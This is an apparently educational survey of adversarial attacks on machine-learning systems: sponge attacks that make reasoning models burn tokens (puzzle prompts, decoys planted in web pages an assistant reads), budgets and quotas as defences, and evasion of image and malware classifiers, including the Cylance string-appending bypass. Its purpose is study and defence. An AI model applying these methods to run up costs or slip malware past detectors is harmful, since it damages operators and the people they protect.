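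They developed the puzzles against one open model and tried them on ten others, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The most effective version limited each puzzle to 256 tokens and produced an average of 18,759 completion tokens, including reasoning. Averages by model ranged from 2,688 for Kimi K2, which has no reasoning stage, to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. GPT-5 averaged 6,783, but each commercial model received only about 15 puzzles. The puzzles transferred between models much better than the blind attacks in the original sponge experiments, probably because any reasoning model will work on a hard puzzle, whatever its parameters.

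Liu and colleagues describe the average response as 6 to 7 times as long as responses to benign queries. They also report 286.7 output tokens per input token for their shortest puzzles, but this ratio compares the response with the attacker's own prompt, so it is not an amplification factor. Gu and colleagues make the same point.

Two comparisons in the results make the attack look less sophisticated and harder to stop. Genuine problems from a US mathematics competition produced 11,926 tokens on average, so the attack produced only about 1.6 times as many tokens as a hard question that a student might ask. When Liu and colleagues asked the same small model for difficult puzzles without giving it special training, the puzzles produced 13,904 tokens on average, and their training method added 35% to that. An attacker without machine-learning expertise could therefore get most of the effect.

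Detection did poorly for the same reason. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a second language model that judged the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. This combination flagged 1.6% of the attacks on one model and 1.1% of the genuine competition problems.

### How 10% of requests can take 64% of the computing

If a share *p* of requests costs *a* times as much as the others, those requests take this share of the total computing:

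*pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *a* = 7, the result is 0.7 / 1.6, or about 44%. Yet when Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which 10% of the requests were attacks, the attacks took 64.3% of the compute time. For the formula to give 64.3%, *a* would have to be about 16, more than double the ratio they report for tokens.

The two results probably differ because they use different baselines. The factor of 6 to 7 is relative to the average of two sets of benign questions, one with short responses (1,158 tokens) and one with longer ones (4,268). The simulation used only the short set as ordinary traffic. Dividing 18,759 by 1,158 gives 16.2, and putting that into the formula gives 64.3%. The match may be partly luck, since 18,759 is an average over ten models and the simulation represented a single server.

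The attacks' share of the computing therefore depends heavily on the operator's ordinary traffic. If all ordinary requests had resembled the longer set, *a* would be 4.4 and the attacks would use 33% of the computing. On a service for mathematicians whose questions resembled the competition problems, the attacks would use about 15%.

The simulation also used few requests. When one of 100 requests was an attack, it took 20.7% of the computing, which implies that *a* was about 26. That result depends on which puzzle was sampled, so the figure for 10% is more reliable.

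### Who pays

Under a flat subscription, the user pays the same fee however long the model reasons, and the provider bears the extra cost. A ReasoningBomb attacker can buy a few subscriptions, stay within the message limits and impose costs well above the fees. An attacker can also run up costs on a company's free website chatbot without paying anything.

Under per-token pricing, an attacker who sends puzzles through their own account pays for the tokens, which removes most of the reason to attack. Attacks make more sense when someone else pays, as when a shop builds a public assistant on a provider's model. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5, so an 18,759-token response costs about 19 cents and a 1,158-token response about 1.2 cents. Ten thousand attack requests a day, or about seven a minute, would cost the shop around $1,900, compared with $116 for the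 same number of simple questions. With OverThink, the attacker doesn't have to send the requests, because the shop's customers trigger the cost whenever the assistant reads the planted page.

An organisation that hosts its own model has already paid for the hardware, so a sponge attack first shows up as slower service or less capacity for other work. If the model runs on cloud machines that scale automatically, the attack raises the bill instead.

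Security practitioners call an attack meant to increase the victim's bill "denial of wallet", by analogy with denial of service. OWASP uses the broader term "unbounded consumption" for excessive use of a model that leads to an outage, degraded service or financial loss. Both terms describe the effect on the victim, not whether a sponge attack caused it.

### Separating sponge attacks from theft and overuse

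One possible cause of a large bill is theft of service, in which someone steals an API credential (the secret key that gives software access to a paid model) and runs their own work at the owner's expense. Each request may be normal in length, and the owner can stop the loss by revoking the key. Revoking the key doesn't help if the cause is a decoy on a web page, because the decoy will still be there when the owner's assistant next reads the page.

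Ordinary overuse involves no attacker. A faulty script may repeat the same request all night, or a new feature may be more popular than the budget allowed for. Users' polite extra words can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

Liu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues carried out their attacks themselves, so their experiments show that sponge attacks work on recent models but not how often criminals use them. To attribute a real incident to a sponge attack, an investigator would need the inputs and token counts for individual requests as well as the bill. Long reasoning about a problem unrelated to the user's question would be strong evidence.

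### When a higher cost becomes a system failure

A model can become several times slower without causing a failure that anyone notices. Gu and colleagues give a simple way to work out when it will matter. Suppose a request normally takes time *T*, and the part under attack accounts for a fraction *f* of that. If the attack makes this part *A* times slower, the whole request takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long. It misses a deadline *D* when

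*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

The slack between an assistant's normal running time and its deadline matters as much as the strength of the attack. For an assistant that normally answers in 10 seconds and times out after 30, if the model accounts for 80% of the normal time, the attack succeeds once the model takes more than 3.5 times as long as usual. If database searches take most of the time and the model only 20%, the threshold rises to 11 times. A sevenfold slowdown would then bring the total to 22 seconds, which is irritating but within the limit.

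This calculation treats each request separately, but most services queue requests. When a share *p* of requests takes *a* times as much server time, the total load is multiplied by 1 − *p* + *pa*. Suppose a server is normally busy 60% of the time. If 10% of its requests take 7 times as much server time, the load rises to 96% and waits grow long. If they take 16.2 times as much, the load is 151% of capacity and the queue keeps growing until the attack ends. A ten-minute attack at that level leaves about five minutes' worth of unfinished work, which takes the server another 13 minutes to clear at normal traffic levels.

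Queues also pass the delay on to users whose requests are normal. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a system in which small devices classify easy images themselves and send doubtful ones to a shared cloud model. By making more images look doubtful, the attacker roughly doubled the load on the cloud model without sending extra requests. In a case study where the cloud model was already near capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took at least ten times as long as before. Another attack filled the shared memory in which a language-model server stores intermediate results, increasing the time to the first token of responses by 20 to 280 times.

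Time-outs and fallbacks determine how an application fails under attack. A time-out leaves the user with no answer instead of a slow one, and an application that retries automatically may process the same decoy several times. Switching to a smaller model keeps the service running, perhaps with worse answers. In an extreme example from Gu and colleagues, batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds did not stop an attack on a system of several linked models. The operator had to choose between processing about 1% of the normal number of inputs and discarding 96.7% of the data.

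### Where a limit has to apply

Gu and colleagues use the term "work budget" for an explicit limit on the work a stage may take on. An admission cap restricts what enters a resource-intensive stage, while an emission cap restricts what comes out. An emission cap protects the next stage, but it reduces work in its own stage only if that stage stops once it reaches the cap. It therefore doesn't reduce the work of the object detector that compares every candidate box before shortening its list of results.

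In a language model the two caps are almost the same, because the computation stops when the output does. The limit has to include the hidden reasoning, because an OverThink attack lengthens the reasoning but not the visible answer. A combined limit stops the computation, but the reasoning may use up the whole allowance, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the customer can then end up paying for an incomplete or empty response.

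Agents need a budget for the whole task. An agent limited to 4,000 tokens per call can still generate 200,000 tokens over 50 calls, and a cap on the length of its final report doesn't limit the tokens it generates in earlier steps. The budget has to count tokens and tool calls across all steps, including those of any other agents the agent starts.

Any stage without a budget remains exposed to sponge attacks. TrackShield, the defence for object-tracking software, caps how many objects enter the matching stage. In a test of TrackShield on a tracker that first computes a description of each object's appearance, that earlier stage took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Similarly, limiting generation in a language-model application does not prevent a slow document search or an overloaded safety filter.

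### What limits do to legitimate long tasks

Liu and colleagues ran their simulation with four limits on response length, so their results show the effect of a token cap. In each case, 10% of the requests were attacks. The third column is the value of *a* that the formula above implies.

| Maximum response (tokens) | Attackers' share of computing | Implied cost ratio *a* | Drop in ordinary requests served |
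|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

A low cap helps, but it would also cut off much legitimate work. Even the 16,384-token cap would have interrupted many of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the competition problems, which averaged 18,136 tokens, and attackers would still have taken more than half of the computing. A cap of 4,096 tokens suits a shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, but no single cap can separate attacks from difficult work in a research or coding tool.

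The limit could instead depend on the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating how much reasoning a request needs from the user's question alone, because an attacker may have written the retrieved text. A question about when humans first landed on Mars shouldn't need 10,000 reasoning tokens, whatever the web page contains. This could work well against OverThink, but in a ReasoningBomb attack the question itself is the puzzle, so even an accurate estimate would allow many reasoning tokens. Instructing a model to be brief is a weaker defence still. Gu and colleagues point out that the model may exceed the stated length and that a malicious user may be able to change the instruction.

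Spending quotas limit total use without restricting individual tasks. With an allowance of 200,000 tokens a day, a user could get about 170 simple answers or 16 solutions to competition problems, and an attacker could send 10 puzzles. This caps the loss per account, but a determined attacker can open more accounts. In an OverThink attack, the decoy uses up the quota of a user who asked a normal question. A quota for the whole organisation caps the bill, but once an attacker exhausts it, the service stops for everyone, which turns a denial-of-wallet attack into a denial of service.

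Gu and colleagues show this trade-off in a test of the system that sends doubtful images to the cloud. Giving each source a budget and prioritising logged-in users protected those users, but couldn't limit the total load from an attacker with many identities. Adding an overall budget for all users who hadn't logged in cut the slowest response times for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%.

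Per-user scheduling seems less harmful to long tasks. Liu and colleagues' simulated server handled requests in order of arrival, so one long puzzle delayed everyone behind it. Dividing computing time equally among active users would limit an attacker with one account in ten to about 10% of the computing, down from 64%. A mathematician with a hard problem would wait longer at busy times but would still get the full solution. However, the approach works less well if attackers have many accounts, and a paused task may still occupy memory that others need. The evidence for language models is encouraging but thin. PD3F, a defence in Gu and colleagues' survey, combines scheduling with stopping excessive outputs early, and its designers report that it raised the capacity available to users during an attack by up to 500%.

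## Evasion attacks: how a small change defeats a classifier

A sponge attack can succeed while every answer the model gives is correct. An evasion attack succeeds only if the answer is wrong. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer on an input *x*, and let *y* be the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, where *d* belongs to an allowed set *D*

The set *D* contains the changes the attacker can make without altering what the input does or means. A malicious program still has to run after the change, and a spam message still has to advertise its product. Image researchers usually let *D* contain every change that moves each colour value by at most a small amount, often 8/255 of the full range. The main advantage of this limit is that anyone can measure it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proxy for two pictures looking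 alike.

An attacker can search for the smallest change that produces an error, or limit the size of the change and look for the one within that limit that produces the most confident error. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, put online in 2017) recommends the second approach, because an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold slightly.

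An evasion attack changes the input and, unlike poisoning, leaves the trained model alone. It also differs from ordinary error because the attacker searches for a change that will cause a mistake. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed how much more damaging such a change can be than random noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to images of handwritten digits, and two small neural networks still classified all of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, tailored to each network, made it misclassify every image. A good score on ordinary or noisy data is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in the worst case.

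Drift is a gradual shift in the incoming data, such as when a software company starts packaging its updates differently. It raises the model's error rate even though nobody has targeted the model. Retraining on recent data usually corrects for drift, but an evader can search again for inputs that fool the retrained model. In malware detection, drift and evasion overlap because criminals keep changing their programs, partly to avoid detectors.

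### A toy malware score

Suppose a classifier scores programs with the formula

*s* = sigmoid(2*a* + 3*b* − 5*c* − 1)

where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The values *a* and *b* are 1 if the program has two suspicious traits, such as scrambled code and a setting that restarts the program whenever the computer boots. The value *c* is the share of the file's content that is typical of harmless software. The classifier flags a file when *s* is at least 0.5.

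A malicious program with both traits and *c* = 0.2 gives *z* = 3 and a score of about 0.95, so the classifier flags it. If the attacker raises *c* to 0.9, *z* falls to −0.5 and the score to about 0.38, so the classifier passes the file. The program behaves as before and still has both suspicious traits.

If the original file was 1 megabyte, the attacker would have to add 7 megabytes of harmless-looking content to reach *c* = 0.9. Slightly more than 3 megabytes would be enough, because the score crosses 0.5 at *c* = 0.8. With a higher threshold, the attacker could add even less. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that operators often set malware classifiers' thresholds conservatively to avoid false positives. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker would need only about 0.7 megabytes.

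The negative weight on *c* may be sensible for files that nobody has manipulated, since harmless programs tend to contain harmless-looking content. But the attacker can add such content with almost no effort. A classifier that didn't use *c* would resist this attack, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

### Following the gradient

The gradient lists, for each feature of the input, how quickly the score changes when that feature increases. In the toy score, the rates inside the sigmoid are 2, 3 and −5, so increasing *c* lowers the score fastest. An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate the gradient, change the input a little in the most useful direction, and repeat.

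Spammers exploited the same weakness by adding words common in legitimate mail, long before anyone calculated gradients for such attacks. Biggio and colleagues extended the idea to more complicated classifiers, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts as the toy formula does, almost always missed the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions.

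A neural network at first seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the score barely changes in any direction and the attacker has no useful gradient to follow. They then changed the search so that it also made the keyword counts resemble those of known harmless files, and the attack succeeded far more often. The network had only been difficult to search, which many designers of defences later mistook for robustness.

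Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". For every image they tried on every network they studied, they found a misclassified version that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye. Their search was slow and used L-BFGS, which Shumailov and colleagues later used for image sponges.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

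*x* + *e* × sign(gradient)

The gradient here is of the model's error, so the step increases that error. To lower a malware score, the attacker would subtract the score's gradient instead. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every feature moves by exactly *e*, the most the limit allows.

A small change to each feature can defeat a classifier because the effects add up. If a linear score has 1,000 features whose weights average 0.1 in absolute value, an attacker who moves each feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. That shift can move a file's sigmoid output from 0.62 to 0.38. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if the weights are similar in size. The gap widens with more features, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of colour values.

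With *e* = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so an operator could not have caught them by looking for uncertain answers. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The arithmetic supports the view that this is enough to cause the weakness, but Rando and colleagues still list the reasons for it among the things the field has struggled to understand.

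Current tests usually repeat the step many times. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker takes a small step, resets any feature that exceeds the limit to that limit, and recalculates the gradient.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

An outsider can often send inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. If the output includes a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. In the toy example, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.92, so the attacker learns that adding harmless content helps. Estimating the gradient once by testing 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,001 queries, so practical attacks often change many features at once and keep the combinations that help.

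A classifier that returns only "malicious" or "harmless" gives the attacker less information, but still enough for a search. If the attacker knows that the toy classifier flags the file at *c* = 0.2 and passes it at *c* = 0.9, they can test the midpoint and halve the interval each time, which locates the crossing point to within 0.006 in seven queries. Attackers on image classifiers can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original in steps, keeping only those that preserve the error.

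OWASP recommends hiding confidence scores and limiting the rate of queries to slow this kind of experimentation, but notes that a rate limit may not suit security monitoring that has to analyse all traffic. Neither measure helps if the attacker can experiment on the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradient to alter an input, and sends that input to the real target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 PDF files, labelled with the target's outputs. Their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of the target. But the simulated attacker knew which features the target used and what type of classifier it was, which an outsider might not.

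Transfer was less reliable in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. Adversarial digits made for one small neural network fooled a second, slightly smaller one 20.3% of the time, and only 6.6% of digits transferred in the other direction. The digits contained the smallest changes that fooled the network they were made for, so many probably lay just past its decision boundary, where a network with a slightly different boundary could still classify them correctly. An attacker can make transfer more likely by making larger changes, but someone may notice them or the input may stop working.

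### Adversarial training

A natural defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. Ordinary training chooses the parameters *w* that minimise the average error *L* over the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error the attacker can cause:

min over *w* of the average of [ max over *d* in *D* of *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*, *w*) ]

At each training step, the software attacks the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the attacked inputs correctly. If the attack takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

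Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model against their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions of this training use PGD, a stronger attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a model that other researchers had trained against PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The model kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

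Adversarial training provides no mathematical guarantee, because it only approximates the worst case and a better attack may still find an error. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues warn that a model trained only against small changes to every pixel has limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the model's answer on a particular input, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. For a linear score, if no feature can move by more than *e*, the score can shift by at most *e* times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 100 in the example with 1,000 features, so if an input scores 3 above the threshold, no change of less than 0.03 per feature can bring it down to the threshold.

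Deep networks need a less direct method. Rando and colleagues cite randomised smoothing, from a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, as an example of a certified defence. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins a large enough share of the votes, a small change to the input can't overturn the majority. The certified radius is the size of change this guarantee covers, and for a 99% share it is about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. The software estimates the share from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to classify.

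The guarantee is that the model's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. *Shadow Attack*, which the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites as an attack on certified defences, exploits this. It makes changes that exceed the certified radius but still look natural, and the model can then certify the wrong label. The proof remains valid, but it covers only changes within the radius, not every change that looks natural. The toy malware attack poses a similar problem, because adding several megabytes to a file is a large change by any numerical measure but doesn't alter what the program does.

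### Input transformation

Some defenders process each input before it reaches the classifier, for example by compressing an image, removing noise or resizing it at random. They hope to destroy the attacker's carefully chosen changes. These methods need little computation and no retraining, but they offer no guarantee without a separate proof.

Defences that transform the input often appear to work because they disrupt the attacker's gradient calculation. Compression, for example, rounds values off, so a tiny change in the input may not change the output at all, and the calculated gradient is zero or meaningless. Because a transformed image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues applied the real transformation when computing the model's answer but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. Where a defence chose its transformation at random, they averaged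 the gradient over many random choices. Their attacks reduced two defences, one based on input transformations and another that used random resizing, to 0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Why fixed attacks gave misleading results

A tester chooses a fixed attack without regard to the defence. If the attack fails, the model may have no adversarial examples within the limit, or the search may have missed them. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, helps the tester determine which explanation is correct. It also matches what a capable attacker would do after learning how the defence works.

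Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients being unusable, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

They also listed warning signs of a failed search. For instance, an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. If a test's results break either rule, the attack is faulty. Researchers then began to treat the absence of five such signs as evidence of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obscured gradients.

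By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against some adaptive attack, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new mathematics. Where gradients were useless, they could estimate the slope from the model's scores, as a query attacker would. Against defences that tried to detect adversarial inputs, they altered an image until its representation inside the network matched that of a genuine image from another category, so the detector had little basis for telling the two apart.

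Many designers also claimed that adding their defence to adversarial training made a model more robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. A defence that hides the gradient also weakens the attack used in training, so the model learns from attacks that are too easy to resist.

Tramèr and colleagues say that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences. The defender has to rule out every method, because the attacker needs only one that works. Similar problems affect tests of defences against prompt injection, where researchers can't easily limit what the attacker may write.

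### How robust classifiers are in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on three standard tests. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Test | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
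| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 result is much higher than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018, although the two tests used different attacks. An attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of these small photographs, with changes that most people would struggle to see. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so later work may have done better.

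The last column overstates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary models also differ in design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training lowered normal accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average.

The attack results come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It is much harder to defeat than a single weak attack, but because the set is fixed, the figures are upper limits on robustness. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), switching from a 100-step PGD attack to AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of eleven robust ImageNet models by between 2.3 and 6 percentage points. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that methods for testing attacks have not kept pace with the attacks, and it presents a public ranking of attack software to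 help testers choose a strong one.

Rando and colleagues think even this simplified problem, in which the attacker makes small changes to a fixed image, is largely unsolved. Attackers trying to evade malware, phishing and network detectors can make much larger changes, as long as the attack still works. Biggio and colleagues also expected that making a detector harder to evade would probably increase false positives. In the earlier example of a SOC's daily alerts, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would roughly double the queue without revealing any more attacks.

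## Evasion of malware, phishing and intrusion detectors

An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently and still have a photograph, but changing a program can break it. According to *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), a modified Windows program must still be a valid file, run and do its malicious work. A phishing page must look enough like a bank's login page that people type in their passwords, and an intruder's network traffic must reach its target and get a response.

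The change to a malicious file doesn't have to be small, though. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that nobody decides by eye whether a program is malicious, so a file that still does its damage after an attacker changes 1,000 bytes is still malware.

### Feature space and problem space

A malware classifier scores a list of numbers computed from a program, not the program itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects (programs, web pages, network connections) the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object *z* into its features *x* = φ(*z*).

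A gradient attack produces a new list of features, *x* + *d*, that the classifier would label harmless. The attacker then needs a working program with those features, but such a program may not exist. Attacks on image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because the features are the pixels themselves.

The toy malware score from the discussion of evasion, sigmoid(2*a* + 3*b* − 5*c* − 1), can illustrate the problem. Suppose the classifier also adds 0.5 inside the sigmoid for every megabyte of file size above 1. The malicious file is 1 megabyte, has both suspicious traits and has *c* = 0.2, so it still scores 0.95. In the feature space, the attacker can raise *c* to 0.9, leave the size alone and get a score of 0.38, well below the threshold of 0.5. To build that file, though, they would have to squeeze 0.8 megabytes of working malware into 0.1 megabytes. If they can only add harmless content,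 *c* and the size rise together. After *m* extra megabytes, the sum inside the sigmoid is

4/(1 + *m*) + 0.5*m* − 1

This reaches its minimum of about 1.33 at *m* = 1.8. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.79, so no amount of padding gets the file past the classifier.

Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra size a side-effect feature, meaning one that changes only because the attacker had to build a real object. Side effects can move the score in either direction, and for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. A realistic attack also has to satisfy four constraints:

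- The attacker can only use the changes available to them. They may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- The object must keep its function, which researchers can check only by testing, since no general method can prove that two programs behave alike.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing. If a scanner strips out code that can never run, harmless code that the attacker added there won't help.

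Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every feature freely, which is rarely possible with software. A successful feature-space experiment therefore shows only that a real attack might be possible.

To show that real attacks were practical, researchers built one against DREBIN, a classifier that checks which permissions, web addresses and components an Android app contains. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier. Their software copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and placed them behind conditions that are always false when the app runs. The phone therefore never executes the added code, but a scanner that only reads the app can't easily tell that.

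DREBIN had detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, or 90%. The attack produced an undetected version of each detected app, usually in less than 100 seconds, except where the code-analysis tool crashed. The altered apps installed and started on an emulator, which is good evidence that they weren't broken but doesn't show that every malicious function survived.

The attacker evaded a hardened version of DREBIN as completely as the original, but had to change more features to do so. The apps that evaded the hardened version differed little in size and similar statistics from those that evaded the original, so counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was.

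### The Cylance case

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to evade CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used a neural network. The researchers turned on detailed logging, which showed the product's score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. They then reverse-engineered the software and found that it turned each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file.

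The product also had a list of a few dozen program families whose verdicts it treated as exceptions, including the video game *Rocket League*. The researchers guessed that Cylance had made this exception after a false alarm and later retrained the model to recognise the game as harmless. If so, strings from the game might strongly influence the score. They copied the strings from the game's main file and added them to the end of a modified copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. Its score rose from −852 to +999. The strings took up about 5 megabytes at first, but 60 kilobytes were enough after the researchers removed those the model didn't use.

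They then tried 384 malicious files. When they added the strings several times over, the product marked 340 of the files (88.54%) as harmless. They also claimed success against all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019, though elsewhere in the same post they wrote that "almost all" of these went from a very bad score to a good one. Text at the end of a Windows program doesn't normally affect what the program does, and nothing blocked the modified files when the researchers ran them on machines protected by Cylance.

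BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass". The company said the flaw could bypass one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and pointed to other layers such as memory protection and script control. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance measured a 50% success rate in internal tests. Skylight added the strings repeatedly, which may partly explain the difference between the two results. The centre judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

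BlackBerry announced a fix that added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The vulnerability notice dates the patch to 21 July, three days after Skylight's post. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for departing from normal practice by publishing without first telling Cylance. In September Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but Skylight couldn't check.

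The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings but thought the remaining features would almost certainly let attackers find other ways to evade detection. If Skylight's guess about the game was right, the weakness also came from an attempt to reduce false positives, which any vendor has to do.

### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many academic attacks target EMBER, a 2018 research classifier that analyses Windows files without running them. EMBER consists of decision trees, so its score changes in jumps and an attacker has to search by trial and error instead of following a gradient. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five attack programs on two large collections of real malware and kept the best altered version of each file. The programs generally needed only a classifier's outputs, not its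 parameters.

| Collection | Files | EMBER detected before the attack | Share of detected files that then evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by malware family | 44,607 | 42.1% | 98.4% |
| Sorted by malware type | 34,327 | 73.4% | 92.2% |

These evasion rates are less alarming than they look, because EMBER missed more than half of the first collection before anyone altered it, and Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked. The attack programs are supposed to preserve function, but one sometimes returned the same output for different inputs, and another produced some files larger than a gigabyte.

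A newer detector did much better. It was released with the dataset described in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, 2025), which has more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including a "challenge" set of malware that antivirus products at first missed. According to Košťál and Jureček, the detector catches 94.5% of ordinary test malware, with 1% false positives, but substantially less of the challenge set. On their own collection of unaltered malware families, it caught 97.6%, compared with EMBER's 42.1%. Attack programs that targeted it directly had relatively little success.

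Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček tried also resisted the attacks, although some weaker ones did not. They tested the products through VirusTotal, a website that ran each file through about 70 antivirus engines. Vendors may configure these engines differently from the products they sell, for example by leaving out analysis of a file's behaviour.

Other researchers have reported more success against commercial products. The table combines figures from Košťál and Jureček with those in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026). Both sets of figures come from the attack designers' own tests, which used different files and products.

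| Attack program | Evasion of EMBER | Evasion of commercial antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | 53.8% | 2.3% on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74.7% | 32–48% |
| MERLIN | 80% | 70% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.7% | 92.6% and 98.5% on two products |

Results against EMBER are a poor guide to results against commercial products. AMG, the least successful of the four programs against commercial products, is also the one whose designers concentrated on producing files that fully work. That may partly explain its low evasion rates, although nobody has compared the four under identical conditions.

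*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) tried a narrower change. Every Windows program lists the system functions it may use, such as those for opening files or encrypting data, and many classifiers rely heavily on this list of imports. The researchers collected 3,799 programs, 678 of them malware and the rest from five harmless categories, such as office tools and multimedia software. Their simulated attacker had similar training data and knew which features the detector used, but not its parameters.

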